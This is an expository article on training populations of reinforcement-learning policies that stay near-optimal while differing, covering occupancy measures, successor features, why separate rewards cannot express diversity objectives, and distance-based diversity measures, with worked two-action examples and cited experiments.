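# Rewarding a population of policies for being different while each stays near-optimal

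## Policies described by where they spend their time

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Training usually produces one *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. Since about 2020, several research groups have instead trained a population of policies on the same task, rewarding the population when its members behave differently and requiring each member to score nearly as well as the best policy. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues did this in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) with a simulated walker that earned reward for standing. The resulting policies stood on both legs or on either one, lifted the free leg forward or backward, spread the legs, or stamped. Researchers hope that such a population will include a policy that still works when the environment changes, and that it will provide skills for later tasks.

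Rewarding policies for being different requires a way to measure the difference. The work described here compares policies by where they spend their time rather than by the parameters of their neural networks, because networks with quite different parameters can act identically.

### Occupancy measures

The standard model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a *task reward* $r(s,a)$, which the papers usually call the extrinsic reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its score is either the average reward per step over an endless run or a discounted total, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead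 is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

The *occupancy measure* $d$ of a policy is the share of time that it spends in each state-action pair. It comes in two versions to match the two scores:

$$d^{\text{avg}}(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),\qquad d^{\gamma}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

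The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the discounted shares add up to one. The choice of version can matter a lot. Suppose a robot takes 50 time steps to get up and then walks forever. Getting up has no weight in the average occupancy, but it makes up about two fifths of the discounted one when $\gamma=0.99$.

With either version the score of a policy becomes a weighted sum,

$$v_\pi=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a),$$

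if one multiplies the discounted total by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of a single step. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove this for both versions. It means that the task reward enters only as a list of fixed weights on the occupancy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is then the maximization of a linear function, and the remaining question is which occupancies are available to maximize over.

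Not all of them are. A walker cannot spend its whole life in mid-air. In the discounted case an occupancy is achievable exactly when its entries are non-negative and satisfy, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The left side is the share of time in $s$. On the right, the first term accounts for runs that begin in $s$ and the second for steps that lead into it. The equations are linear, so the achievable occupancies form a convex polytope $\mathcal K$, a polygon generalized to many dimensions. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an MDP with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has a polytope of dimension $|S|(|A|-1)$. The polytope is also the smallest convex set containing the occupancies of all deterministic policies, so each corner is the occupancy of a policy that never randomizes.

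"Convex" here means that any weighted average of two achievable occupancies is also achievable. If a coin toss at the start decides which of two policies to run, the resulting occupancy is the average of the two policies' occupancies, and some single memoryless policy always has that same occupancy. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state generally doesn't produce this policy, because the two policies visit the states with different frequencies. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) illustrates this for an MDP with three states, where the shares of time spent in each state fill a triangle.

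We can also recover the policy from its occupancy, using $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$ in every state the policy visits. In states it never visits, the action probabilities are arbitrary and have no effect on behaviour. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) uses this near one-to-one match to justify treating occupancy as a complete description of behaviour. The match depends on counting actions as well as states because, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, several policies can share one *state* occupancy.

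### One state, two actions

The smallest interesting MDP has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. A policy is a single number $p$, the probability of choosing $a$, and its occupancy is $(p,\,1-p)$ in both the average and discounted cases. The polytope is the line segment between $(0,1)$, where the policy always chooses $b$, and $(1,0)$, where it always chooses $a$. All policies spend all their time in the one state, so state occupancy can't distinguish them.

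Even the full occupancy records only how often things happen, not in what order. In this example, a machine that strictly alternates $a,b,a,b$ has the same average occupancy, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, as one that tosses a fair coin at every step. The alternating machine must remember its last action, so it is not a policy in the sense above, and the one-to-one match does not cover it.

The task value of a policy is $p\,r(a)+(1-p)\,r(b)$, which is linear in $p$. It is highest at one end of the segment unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every $p$ gives the same value. Diversity objectives are nonlinear in $p$, and it matters whether they are convex or concave.

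A function is *convex* if its value at a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of its values there:

$$f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)\;\le\;\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(y)\qquad\text{for } 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The graph of a convex function lies on or below its chords. Reversing the inequality gives a *concave* function, whose graph lies on or above them. Entropy, the usual measure of how random a choice is, is concave. Here it equals $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and peaks at $p=\tfrac12$. The squared distance from a fixed policy is convex. If the fixed policy chooses $a$ with probability 0.3, the squared distance between the two occupancies is $2(p-0.3)^2$, which is zero at $p=0.3$ and rises to 0.18 at $p=0$ and 0.98 at $p=1$.

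So the policy furthest from $p=0.3$ is "always $a$", which is at a corner. This follows from convexity. By the inequality above, a convex function at a point between $x$ and $y$ cannot exceed the larger of $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so no interior point can have a higher value than the best corner. We can therefore expect maximizing a convex function over occupancies to produce deterministic policies.

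Climbing a convex function can end at a local maximum well below the best one. In the same example, a search that starts at $p=0.2$ and always moves away from 0.3 ends at $p=0$, with a score of 0.18 instead of 0.98. This can't happen with a concave function, where climbing from any starting point leads to the maximum. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) proved in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* that one popular diversity objective is also convex. It rewards each policy for visiting states from which a classifier can tell which policy is running. They warned that training can therefore settle on a less diverse population than is possible, though they noted that random initialization and noisy updates may reduce the problem in practice.

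Eysenbach and colleagues studied a close relative of that objective, the mutual information between a policy's identity and the states it visits. They showed that the policies that maximize it lie at corners of the set of achievable state occupancies, but do not necessarily cover all the corners. In one of their three-state examples, only two distinct policies emerge, however many one trains. Some diversity objectives in use are not convex, so the argument above does not apply to them, and the best place for a policy may well be in the interior of the set.

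### Successor features

A robot's joint angles vary continuously, and nobody can write down a table with an entry for each state-action pair. The usual remedy is to describe each pair by a *feature vector* $\phi(s,a)$, a fairly short list of numbers, and to average that. In the control tasks of the DOMiNO paper the features are the positions and velocities of the body's joints. The average is the policy's vector of *successor features*,

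$$\psi_\pi=\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

If $\phi$ is one-hot, with one entry for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for the current pair and 0 elsewhere, then the sum is the occupancy itself, so $\psi_\pi=d_\pi$. In the two-action example, $\phi(a)=(1,0)$ and $\phi(b)=(0,1)$ give $\psi=(p,1-p)$.

The name comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), which generalizes Peter Dayan's "successor representation", a prediction of how often each state will occur in future. The paper defines successor features as a discounted sum of features starting from a given state and action. Averaging this sum over the policy's starting state-action pairs and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the $\psi_\pi$ above. The goal was to reuse what an agent has learned when the reward changes but the environment does not. If the reward is a weighted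 sum of the features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, then the policy's value is $w\cdot\psi_\pi$, so evaluating the policy under a new reward requires only a new $w$.

Successor features therefore keep only a policy's value under each reward of the form $w\cdot\phi$. Two policies with the same $\psi$ have the same value under every such reward, but they can otherwise behave differently. Suppose we add a third action, $c$, to the one-state example and use a single feature, the direction of a leg's movement, which is $-1$ for $a$, $+1$ for $b$ and $0$ for $c$. A policy that always chooses $c$ keeps the leg still, while one that chooses $a$ and $b$ half the time each kicks it back and forth. Both policies have $\psi=0$, so a diversity objective computed from $\psi$ can't distinguish them.

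Real feature sets have the same weakness. A joint that turns only between fixed limits has an average velocity of zero over a long run, however hard it swings, so its velocity entry in an average-case $\psi$ does little to distinguish policies. The squared velocity would distinguish them better. At one step of their analysis, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues treat the correspondence between policies and successor features as one-to-one, which is true for one-hot features but not in general.

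The distance between two policies' average feature vectors is called the maximum mean discrepancy. For some feature maps, including that of the Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the policies' state-action distributions are identical, so the averages lose no information about those distributions. The Gaussian map has infinitely many entries, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis approximate it with $D$ randomly drawn cosine functions of the state and action. They prove that the probability of a given error in the distance falls exponentially as $D$ and the number of sampled runs grow. For more complex robots, $D$ needs to grow only in proportion to the number of state and action variables. The drawback is that this distance reflects every difference in state and action, including ones that nobody would call a different way of doing the task. A hand-picked $\phi$ loses information, but the person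 who picks it has some control over which differences it ignores.

### The general problem

We can now write the problem down. For a population of $n$ policies with occupancies $d_1,\dots,d_n$,

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \text{Diversity}(d_1,\dots,d_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_i(s,a)\ \ge\ \alpha\,v^*\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $v^*$ is the best achievable task value and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the *optimality ratio*. Diversity is a number computed jointly from all the policies' occupancies or successor features, and it is larger when they differ more. Common choices are distances and determinants. A problem like this, which maximizes one quantity while keeping another above a threshold, is a *constrained MDP*.

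Only optimal policies qualify at $\alpha=1$, while at $\alpha=0$, if rewards are non-negative, every policy qualifies and diversity is the only objective. The ratio only works when $v^*$ is positive. If the best value is $-10$, 90% of it is $-9$, which no policy can reach.

The constraint is linear in the occupancy, so it cuts a piece off the polytope. In the two-action example with $r(a)=1$, $r(b)=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.9$, a policy qualifies if $p+0.8(1-p)\ge 0.9$, or $p\ge\tfrac12$. The two policies furthest apart are now $p=1$ and $p=\tfrac12$. The second is at a new corner created by the cut, and it is not deterministic. It uses all of the permitted 10% loss to choose the worse action half the time, which is perhaps not the intended kind of difference. If $r(b)$ were 0.95, the constraint would exclude nothing and the population could consist of "always $a$" and "always $b$". If $r(b)$ were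 0, the second policy could get no lower than $p=0.9$. The available diversity depends on whether the task has several good solutions, which $\alpha$ cannot create.

### Where the problem came from

Interest in finding many different solutions predates these methods and came from evolutionary computation, where programs improve by mutation and selection. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that an objective can misdirect a search so that it never reaches the goal. Their *novelty search* ignored the objective and favoured candidates whose behaviour was new. It did significantly better than search guided by the objective on a maze and a two-legged walking task.

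*Quality-diversity* algorithms restored performance as a goal alongside diversity. Mouret and Clune introduced the best known of them, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few features of behaviour and divides their range into cells, and the algorithm keeps the best solution it has found for each cell. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, compared this with natural evolution, which optimizes within each niche while it spreads into new ones. Researchers normally choose the features by hand. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis note that for a two-legged robot they typically use the pattern of foot contacts. The number of features has to be small because the number of cells grows exponentially with it.

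Around 2020, reinforcement learning researchers began to combine task reward and diversity in one training objective. Kumar and colleagues gave a policy a bonus for distinguishable skills, and Parker-Holder and colleagues optimized a population jointly. In 2021, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues stated the constrained problem in terms of successor features and built their population one policy at a time. In 2022, DOMiNO defined diversity on the policies' occupancies and trained all the policies at once.

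This formulation is still in use. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) lists papers from 2020 to 2025 that combine diversity with a quality constraint of this general form, and *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) uses it for robot manipulation. Braun and colleagues also point out that the approach is close to novelty search. A common novelty score sums the logarithm of each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour, while their diversity objective averages the squares of these distances.

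## Why no separate reward for each policy expresses the objective

We can't split a diversity objective into $n$ ordinary reward functions, one for each policy, if the objective ignores the order of the policies and gives a population of identical policies less than the top score. Such a split would make the problem above much easier, because we could train the policies on separate machines with any standard algorithm, without exchanging information between them.

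### The argument

Suppose policy $i$ has a fixed reward function $r_i$. Writing $r_i\cdot d_i$ for the weighted sum $\sum_{s,a} r_i(s,a)\,d_i(s,a)$, the population's total is

$$r_1\cdot d_1+r_2\cdot d_2+\dots+r_n\cdot d_n .$$

Each term depends on only one policy, so the total is highest exactly when each term is at its maximum. If $A_i$ is the set of policies optimal for $r_i$, the populations with the highest total are those whose first policy is in $A_1$, second is in $A_2$, and so on. These populations form the product set $A_1\times\dots\times A_n$.

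Renumbering the policies doesn't change a diversity objective, because the distance from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ equals the distance from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues (2020) note in *Multiple Plans are Better than One* that any permutation of an optimal population is therefore also optimal.

Suppose $n=2$ and some pair of rewards has exactly the same best populations as the diversity objective. Let $(\pi,\pi')$ be one of them. Then $(\pi',\pi)$ is another. So $\pi$ is in $A_1$ because of the first population and in $A_2$ because of the second. This means $(\pi,\pi)$ is in the product set, so it is a best population under the separate rewards, although its diversity is zero. For larger $n$, the same steps show that every member of a best population is in every $A_i$, so $n$ copies of one policy would be optimal under the separate rewards.

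This is a worked argument, not a published theorem about populations, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), discussed later, proves a very similar result for single policies.

The argument still holds under the near-optimality constraint, because the constraint applies to each policy separately with the same threshold. The populations that satisfy it therefore also form a product set that stays the same when the policies are renumbered. The argument doesn't rely on $r_i\cdot d_i$ being linear either, so it covers any score computed from one policy at a time, including a bonus for acting randomly.

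*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a related proof for a single network that takes a skill label as input and should behave differently for each label. If the network acts uniformly at random, its actions don't depend on the label, so the skills are all the same even though each is as random as possible.

The failure isn't a matter of ties either. Write $R(\pi,\pi')$ for the total under separate rewards. Then

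$$R(\pi,\pi')+R(\pi',\pi)=R(\pi,\pi)+R(\pi',\pi'),$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. Separate rewards therefore cannot score both orderings of a diverse pair above both pairs of copies, by however small a margin.

### What separate rewards can still do

In the two-action example, a population of two policies is a point $(p_1,p_2)$ in the unit square. The squared distance between their occupancies is $2(p_1-p_2)^2$, which reaches its maximum of 2 at the corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and is zero along the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The total of two separate rewards is a linear function on the square. It can reach its maximum at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ only if it is constant, in which case every population gets the same total reward.

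Separate rewards can pick out one diverse population, but they can't reproduce the objective's whole set of best populations. If $r_1$ favours $a$ and $r_2$ favours $b$, the only best population is $(1,0)$, which is as diverse as possible. Losing the other corner, $(0,1)$, doesn't matter here. But to write these rewards, the designer had to know already that the answer was "always $a$" and "always $b$", and for a walker with dozens of joints, it is hard to know which behaviours to reward.

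The gradient of the objective produces such rewards for any best population, once we have it. Let $D$ be a differentiable diversity objective and $d_1^*,\dots,d_n^*$ a population that maximizes it. Mix a little of some other achievable occupancy $d$ into $d_i^*$. The result is achievable, because $\mathcal K$ is convex, and it cannot raise the diversity. Hence

$$\nabla_{d_i}D(d_1^*,\dots,d_n^*)\cdot(d-d_i^*)\le 0\qquad\text{for every } d \text{ in } \mathcal K .$$

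The gradient has one entry for each state-action pair, so we can read it as a reward function, and by the inequality $d_i^*$ is optimal for it. At $(1,0)$ this reward gives the first policy $+2$ for $a$ and $-2$ for $b$, and the second policy the opposite. At $(0,1)$ all the signs change, so the rewards depend on the solution at which we compute the gradient.

A bad population can also pass this test. When $p_1=p_2$ the gradient is zero, so every policy is optimal for it, and two identical copies pass even though they are the least diverse population possible. The inequality also allows ties between $d_i^*$ and much worse policies, which is partly why fixed weights on task reward and diversity reward do not in general enforce a constraint.

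The symmetry has one exception in practice. In DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues train the first policy on the task reward alone and use its value to estimate $v^*$. In a population of two, the second policy then only has to move away from a fixed point, so a fixed reward does express the problem if a single corner of the polytope is furthest from that point. With three or more policies, those after the first are still interchangeable, and the argument applies to them as long as duplicates among them lower the diversity.

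### Rewarding the distance between current states

One obvious fix is to let the reward depend on what the other policies are doing. For example, one could run two policies side by side and, at each step, reward both with the squared distance between their current feature vectors. This reward is a fixed function of the joint state, and renumbering the policies doesn't change it. It gives a high score to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and zero to two copies of "always $a$".

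Unfortunately it measures the wrong thing. Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the feature vectors of two state-action pairs drawn independently from the two occupancies. Each is its mean $\psi_i$ plus a deviation. When we expand the square, the cross terms average to zero and leave

$$\mathbb E\|\phi_1-\phi_2\|^2=\|\psi_1-\psi_2\|^2+V_1+V_2,\qquad V_i=\mathbb E\|\phi_i-\psi_i\|^2 .$$

The two variance terms reward each policy for varying its own behaviour, whatever the other policy does. For example, two identical coin-flipping policies choose different actions half the time. The squared distance is 2 when their actions differ and 0 when they match, so the policies score 1 on average. This score comes entirely from the variance terms, which contribute one half each, because the distance between the policies' successor features is 0.

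This does no harm in the two-action example without a constraint, because $(1,0)$ still has the top score of 2, but it can reverse the ranking when there is a constraint. Take $r(a)=1$, $r(b)=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.92$, so a policy qualifies if $p\ge 0.6$. The two qualifying policies furthest apart are $p=1$ and $p=0.6$, with a squared distance of 0.32. Their variances add 0.48, for a joint-state score of 0.80. Two identical policies with $p=0.6$ score 0.96, the highest of any qualifying pair, so an algorithm that maximized this reward perfectly would return two copies of the same policy.

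If the policies run in step with each other, their states are not independent draws, and the formula gains a term equal to minus twice the covariance of the two feature vectors. Two copies of the same walking gait then score zero if they move in unison, but score high if one starts half a stride later.

We can repair the formula by running each policy twice. Half the average squared distance between two independent runs of one policy equals its variance, and subtracting both policies' variances leaves exactly $\|\psi_1-\psi_2\|^2$. So a fixed function of four simultaneous runs expresses this diversity objective, but only if the two runs meant for each policy use the same policy and neither reacts to the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning, where one agent chooses all the actions, cannot enforce those conditions.

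Joint rewards suit teams better. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) consider $N$ agents that divide their effort among $M$ tasks. One function combines the agents' efforts on a task into a task score, and another combines the task scores into a team reward. They compare the best team reward when agents may divide their effort differently with the best when all must divide it the same way. If both functions are sums or means, the two rewards are equal, because the best choice for one agent is the best choice for all. If each task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it and the team reward is the mean over two tasks, two agents that specialize in different tasks earn 1, while two identical agents earn at most one half.

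Whether agents that differ can earn a higher joint reward than identical ones depends on the curvature of the task score. If the score strictly rises whenever the same total effort is spread less evenly over the agents, they can, unless the best identical allocations all put everyone on a single task. If the score rises with evenness instead, they never can. Amir and colleagues trained agents in simulated games of capture, tag and football, and the gains they measured agreed with the theory. A fixed joint reward can thus make diversity necessary, but this is because the agents contribute to one shared outcome. In the population problem, each policy runs alone and has to do the whole task.

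In other work, the variance is the goal. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores a set of trajectories by multiplying a factor for their returns by a factor for their diversity. The aim is to stop training from collapsing onto a single behaviour, so one policy that behaves in many ways counts as a success, even though it would not count as a diverse population.

### Sets of acceptable policies

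Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through a reward function. One of their three kinds of task is a *set of acceptable policies*, a list of deterministic policies any of which would do. A reward function expresses the list if every listed policy is optimal from the start state and every other policy is strictly worse. In a weaker version, the listed policies may differ in value as long as each one has a higher value than every unlisted policy. The rewards must be Markov, so they may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history.

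The main counterexample in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the two same-action policies optimal, because whether an action is optimal in one state cannot depend on which optimal action the policy takes in the other. Replacing the two states with "first policy" and "second policy" gives the two-action population. The paper calls this counterexample the entailment case, to distinguish it from a less interesting one in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches.

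Such lists are not rare. Abel and colleagues showed that a linear program can be used to check whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, to find it. They tested 200 random lists for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings some lists had no suitable reward, although the weaker version was easier to satisfy. The share of expressible lists fell as the policies on a list became more different. This suggests that a varied set of behaviours is less likely to have a suitable reward, though Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to these small environments.

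Even if a reward can express a list of acceptable policies, it would not by itself give us a diverse population. Abel and colleagues count a task as solved once the agent has found any policy on the list. In their grid-world experiment, the list had two policies, and learning succeeded when the agent's policy matched either. Ten agents trained on the same reward could all find the same one. We can check whether a policy is acceptable by looking at that policy alone, but whether "always $a$" belongs in a diverse pair depends on what the other policy does. To turn the diversity requirement into a list, we would have to list populations instead of policies, and the counterexample would apply again.

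The two-state result relies on the Markov restriction, since a reward that also depended on the action taken in the first state could express that task. The argument about populations holds even if each reward can depend on its policy's own past, because the missing information is about the other policies.

Using several rewards at once helps more. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of rewards can characterize it. The two-action example shows how extra linear conditions might help. If we require both $p_1+p_2\ge 1$ and $p_1+p_2\le 1$, the only deterministic populations left are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. But two identical policies that choose each action with probability $1/2$ also satisfy both conditions, so this works only if we rule out random policies.

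### A reward that changes during training

One might reply that a reward doesn't have to be fixed. In their paper on convex MDPs, Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for a single policy, a fixed reward is not always enough, because it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and some objectives don't. Entropy in the two-action example is such an objective, since its only maximum is at $p=\tfrac12$. They claim that a *sequence* of rewards is enough if the objective is to minimize a convex function $f(d)$.

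The method is a game in which one player chooses a reward and the other trains a policy on it, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the simplest version, the reward in each round is the negative gradient of $f$ at the average occupancy of all the policies so far. To maximize entropy, we set $f$ to negative entropy, so the reward for an action is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the average share of time spent on it. Suppose the first policy has $p=0.9$. The rewards are about 0.11 for $a$ and 2.30 for $b$, so the next policy always chooses $b$. The average $p$ falls to 0.45, which makes $a$ the rarer action, so the third policy always chooses $a$. The average then moves to 0.63, 0.48 and 0.58 as it approaches one half.

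After the first round, every policy in this sequence is deterministic and has zero entropy, and only the average converges. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for suitable choices of the two players' algorithms, the gap between $f$ at the average and its best possible value shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds.

Distance-based diversity objectives fail the condition because they are convex functions that we want to *maximize*. The convex-MDP paper notes this for the classifier-based objective, which gives a convex problem only when minimized, as in imitating an expert. The DOMiNO paper says the same of its own objectives and relies on experiments instead of the theorem.

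A guarantee about averages is of little use here, because the populations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both perfect but their average, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, is a pair of identical policies that each flip a coin. For non-convex problems the method still gives a lower and an upper bound on the best value, but in this example it could end at that average, where we would learn only that the best diversity lies between 0 and 2.

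Milosevic and Scherf describe such objectives as convex MDPs. This seems to be a mistake, because they define a convex MDP as maximizing a concave function but prove that the diversity measure they maximize is convex. Their main argument doesn't depend on the label. When a neural network represents the policy, the search is non-convex even for an ordinary reward, and the usual actor-critic algorithms take small steps towards a local optimum. They can do the same here, using the objective's gradient at the current policy as the reward for each step. Q-learning would need modification, because the equation it solves does not describe the best policy for a nonlinear objective.

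Without convexity, the provable guarantees are weaker. Ghasemi and colleagues maximize a sum of task reward and pairwise divergences between occupancies. In each round, they compute the gradient at the current population, use linear programming to find the best policy for each member's gradient reward, and move each member's occupancy part of the way toward that policy's occupancy. So each policy does have a separate, fixed reward within a round. They prove that this converges to a stationary point, where no small change brings a first-order improvement, if every entry of an occupancy is required to be at least some small positive number. Within this restricted set, several copies of the best policy for the task reward are also a stationary point, because the gradient of the divergence is zero where the occupancies are identical. The algorithm starts from random policies, which doesn't rule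 out converging to such copies.

A changing reward is still enough to train with, but it no longer defines the task. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, distinguish rewards that define what the agent should do from rewards that act as "bread crumbs" to help it learn. Gradient rewards are the second kind. The diversity objective defines the task, and training has to keep recomputing the rewards from the occupancies or successor features of the whole population, so the policies cannot train in isolation.

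## Diversity measured by distance

The training rewards come from the gradient of the diversity objective, so the objective determines where the policies end up. Many objectives in use add up distances between policies, and some of these sums are largest when several policies are identical. This happens with just four policies in the two-action example.

Take a single feature, with $\phi(a)=1$ and $\phi(b)=0$. Then $\psi=p$, and each of the four policies in a population is a position between 0 and 1. Suppose both actions earn the same task reward, so every position qualifies as near-optimal. Three possible populations are two pairs of copies at opposite ends, $(0,0,1,1)$; three copies at one end and one policy at the other, $(0,0,0,1)$; and four evenly spaced policies, $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,1)$. If the goal is four different policies, the evenly spaced population is the best of the three.

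### Adding up the distances between pairs

An obvious measure is the sum of squared distances over all pairs,

$$\sum_{i<j}\|\psi_i-\psi_j\|^2 .$$

The sum of squared pairwise distances is 4 for $(0,0,1,1)$, where four pairs are a distance of 1 apart, and 3 for $(0,0,0,1)$, where three pairs are. Even spacing has the lowest sum of the three, $\tfrac39+\tfrac89+1\approx 2.22$, because three pairs are $\tfrac13$ apart, two are $\tfrac23$ apart and only one is 1 apart.

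This happens because the sum equals $n\sum_i\|\psi_i-\bar\psi\|^2$, where $\bar\psi$ is the population's mean, so it depends only on the policies' distances from the mean. The reward for policy $i$ is $2n\,\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\bar\psi)$, which pushes it away from the mean, and two copies get the same push. Using plain distances instead of squares doesn't help, since $(0,0,1,1)$ still scores 4 while even spacing scores 3.33. Extra dimensions don't necessarily help either. On a unit sphere, four policies at the corners of a regular tetrahedron have a summed squared distance of 16, and so do two pairs of copies at opposite poles.

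### Overlap between occupancies

Ghasemi and colleagues also sum over pairs, but they compare the occupancies directly and need no features. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two occupancies with average $m=\tfrac12(d_i+d_j)$ it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(d_i,d_j)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(d_i\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(d_j\,\|\,m),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,m)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\log_2\frac{d(s,a)}{m(s,a)} .$$

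The distance is 0 if the two policies have the same occupancy and 1 if they never visit the same state-action pair. Because it can't exceed 1, two pairs of copies have a total distance of at most 4, while four policies that never overlap have a total of 6. Two pairs of copies therefore score lower whenever the environment allows four policies that don't overlap. The two-action example doesn't allow this, and $(0,0,1,1)$ again has the highest total.

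The divergence ignores how far apart two states are. Two routes through a grid that are one column apart can count as completely different, just like two routes through different rooms. Ghasemi and colleagues warn that a poor description of behaviour lets trivial differences produce a high diversity score.

They combine diversity with the task by a fixed weight $\lambda$ and maximize

$$\frac1n\sum_i r\cdot d_i+\lambda\,\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}(d_i,d_j).$$

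Both terms are averages, over policies and over pairs, so $\lambda$ keeps roughly the same meaning as the population grows. Nothing in this formula keeps an individual policy near-optimal, because a policy that earns little can make up for it by being different. Differentiating gives the reward for policy $i$:

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j\neq i}\log_2\frac{2\,d_i(s,a)}{d_i(s,a)+d_j(s,a)} .$$

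Each logarithm is 1 where policy $j$ never goes, 0 where both policies go equally often, and arbitrarily negative where $j$ goes but $i$ hardly ever does, so the reward strengthens any existing difference between the policies.

The convergence proof mentioned earlier requires every occupancy entry to be at least some $\delta>0$ because the logarithm has no lower limit. After $T$ iterations, the smallest gap to a stationary point is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T+1}$, with a constant that includes $L=\lambda(1+\delta)/4\delta^2$, a limit on how fast the gradient can change. A 19-by-19 grid with five actions has about 1,800 state-action pairs, so $\delta$ must be below $1/1800$, and $L$ exceeds six million at $\lambda=8$. The experiments ran for at most 30 iterations, so the theorem can't explain much of their success.

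Those experiments used simulated grid worlds of that size, divided into four or nine rooms with a door between neighbouring rooms. The agent started in the top left room, received a large reward for reaching a goal in the bottom right one, and returned to the start. Walls and obstacles carried penalties. In most of the tests, a move went in the chosen direction 95% of the time. Each trial placed the doors, obstacles, start and goal at random.

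The first test compared two ways of climbing the objective. Projected gradient ascent takes a step along the gradient, which usually leaves the set of achievable occupancies, and then looks for the nearest achievable point. The Frank-Wolfe method is the linear-programming procedure described earlier, with a line search to choose how far each step goes. It never leaves the achievable set, so there is nothing to project. With two policies, four rooms and $\lambda=8$, the averages over ten trials were:

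| Method | Reward per policy | Diversity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | −39.02 | 0.34 | 1,488.76 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 13.24 | 0.50 | 26.90 |

Ghasemi and colleagues attribute the gap to small projection errors, which reduce both reward and diversity. Their projection solver ran for at most ten iterations, so a more accurate one might have narrowed the gap in quality, but it would have taken even longer. Both methods maximize the same objective, so the comparison is about optimization and isn't evidence for or against Jensen-Shannon divergence as a measure of diversity.

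The second test varied $\lambda$ in the nine-room world with six policies, matching the number of door combinations that lead to the goal without detours. At $\lambda=2$ several policies were almost identical. Diversity rose with $\lambda$ while reward fell only slightly, until reward dropped sharply around $\lambda=8$. From there on, the best population in some trials contained policies that never reached the goal and were as different as possible. The scale of the rewards makes this plausible. Reaching the goal gives 200 and every other ordinary step gives −1.2, so a policy that needs about 30 steps averages roughly 5.5 per step, while at $\lambda=8$ the diversity term can add as much as 8. A weight that works in one environment may therefore be far too high in another with smaller rewards.

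Even at $\lambda=8$, in one trial with six policies, two pairs used the same doors. In another trial, four policies all took distinct routes, but six policies took only five clearly distinct ones. Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that local optima and the limited number of good routes cause this overlap. The objective may also contribute, because having two identical policies among six lowers diversity by at most a fifteenth of its maximum.

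Randomness in the environment also affected diversity. With two policies in the four-room world, unreliable movement made hitting obstacles so likely that the algorithm returned policies with low reward and near-maximal diversity. As movement became more reliable, the policies headed for the goal and diversity fell, reaching its lowest point when 80% of moves went as intended. Beyond that, diversity rose again as the two routes became easier to keep separate.

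### Telling policies apart

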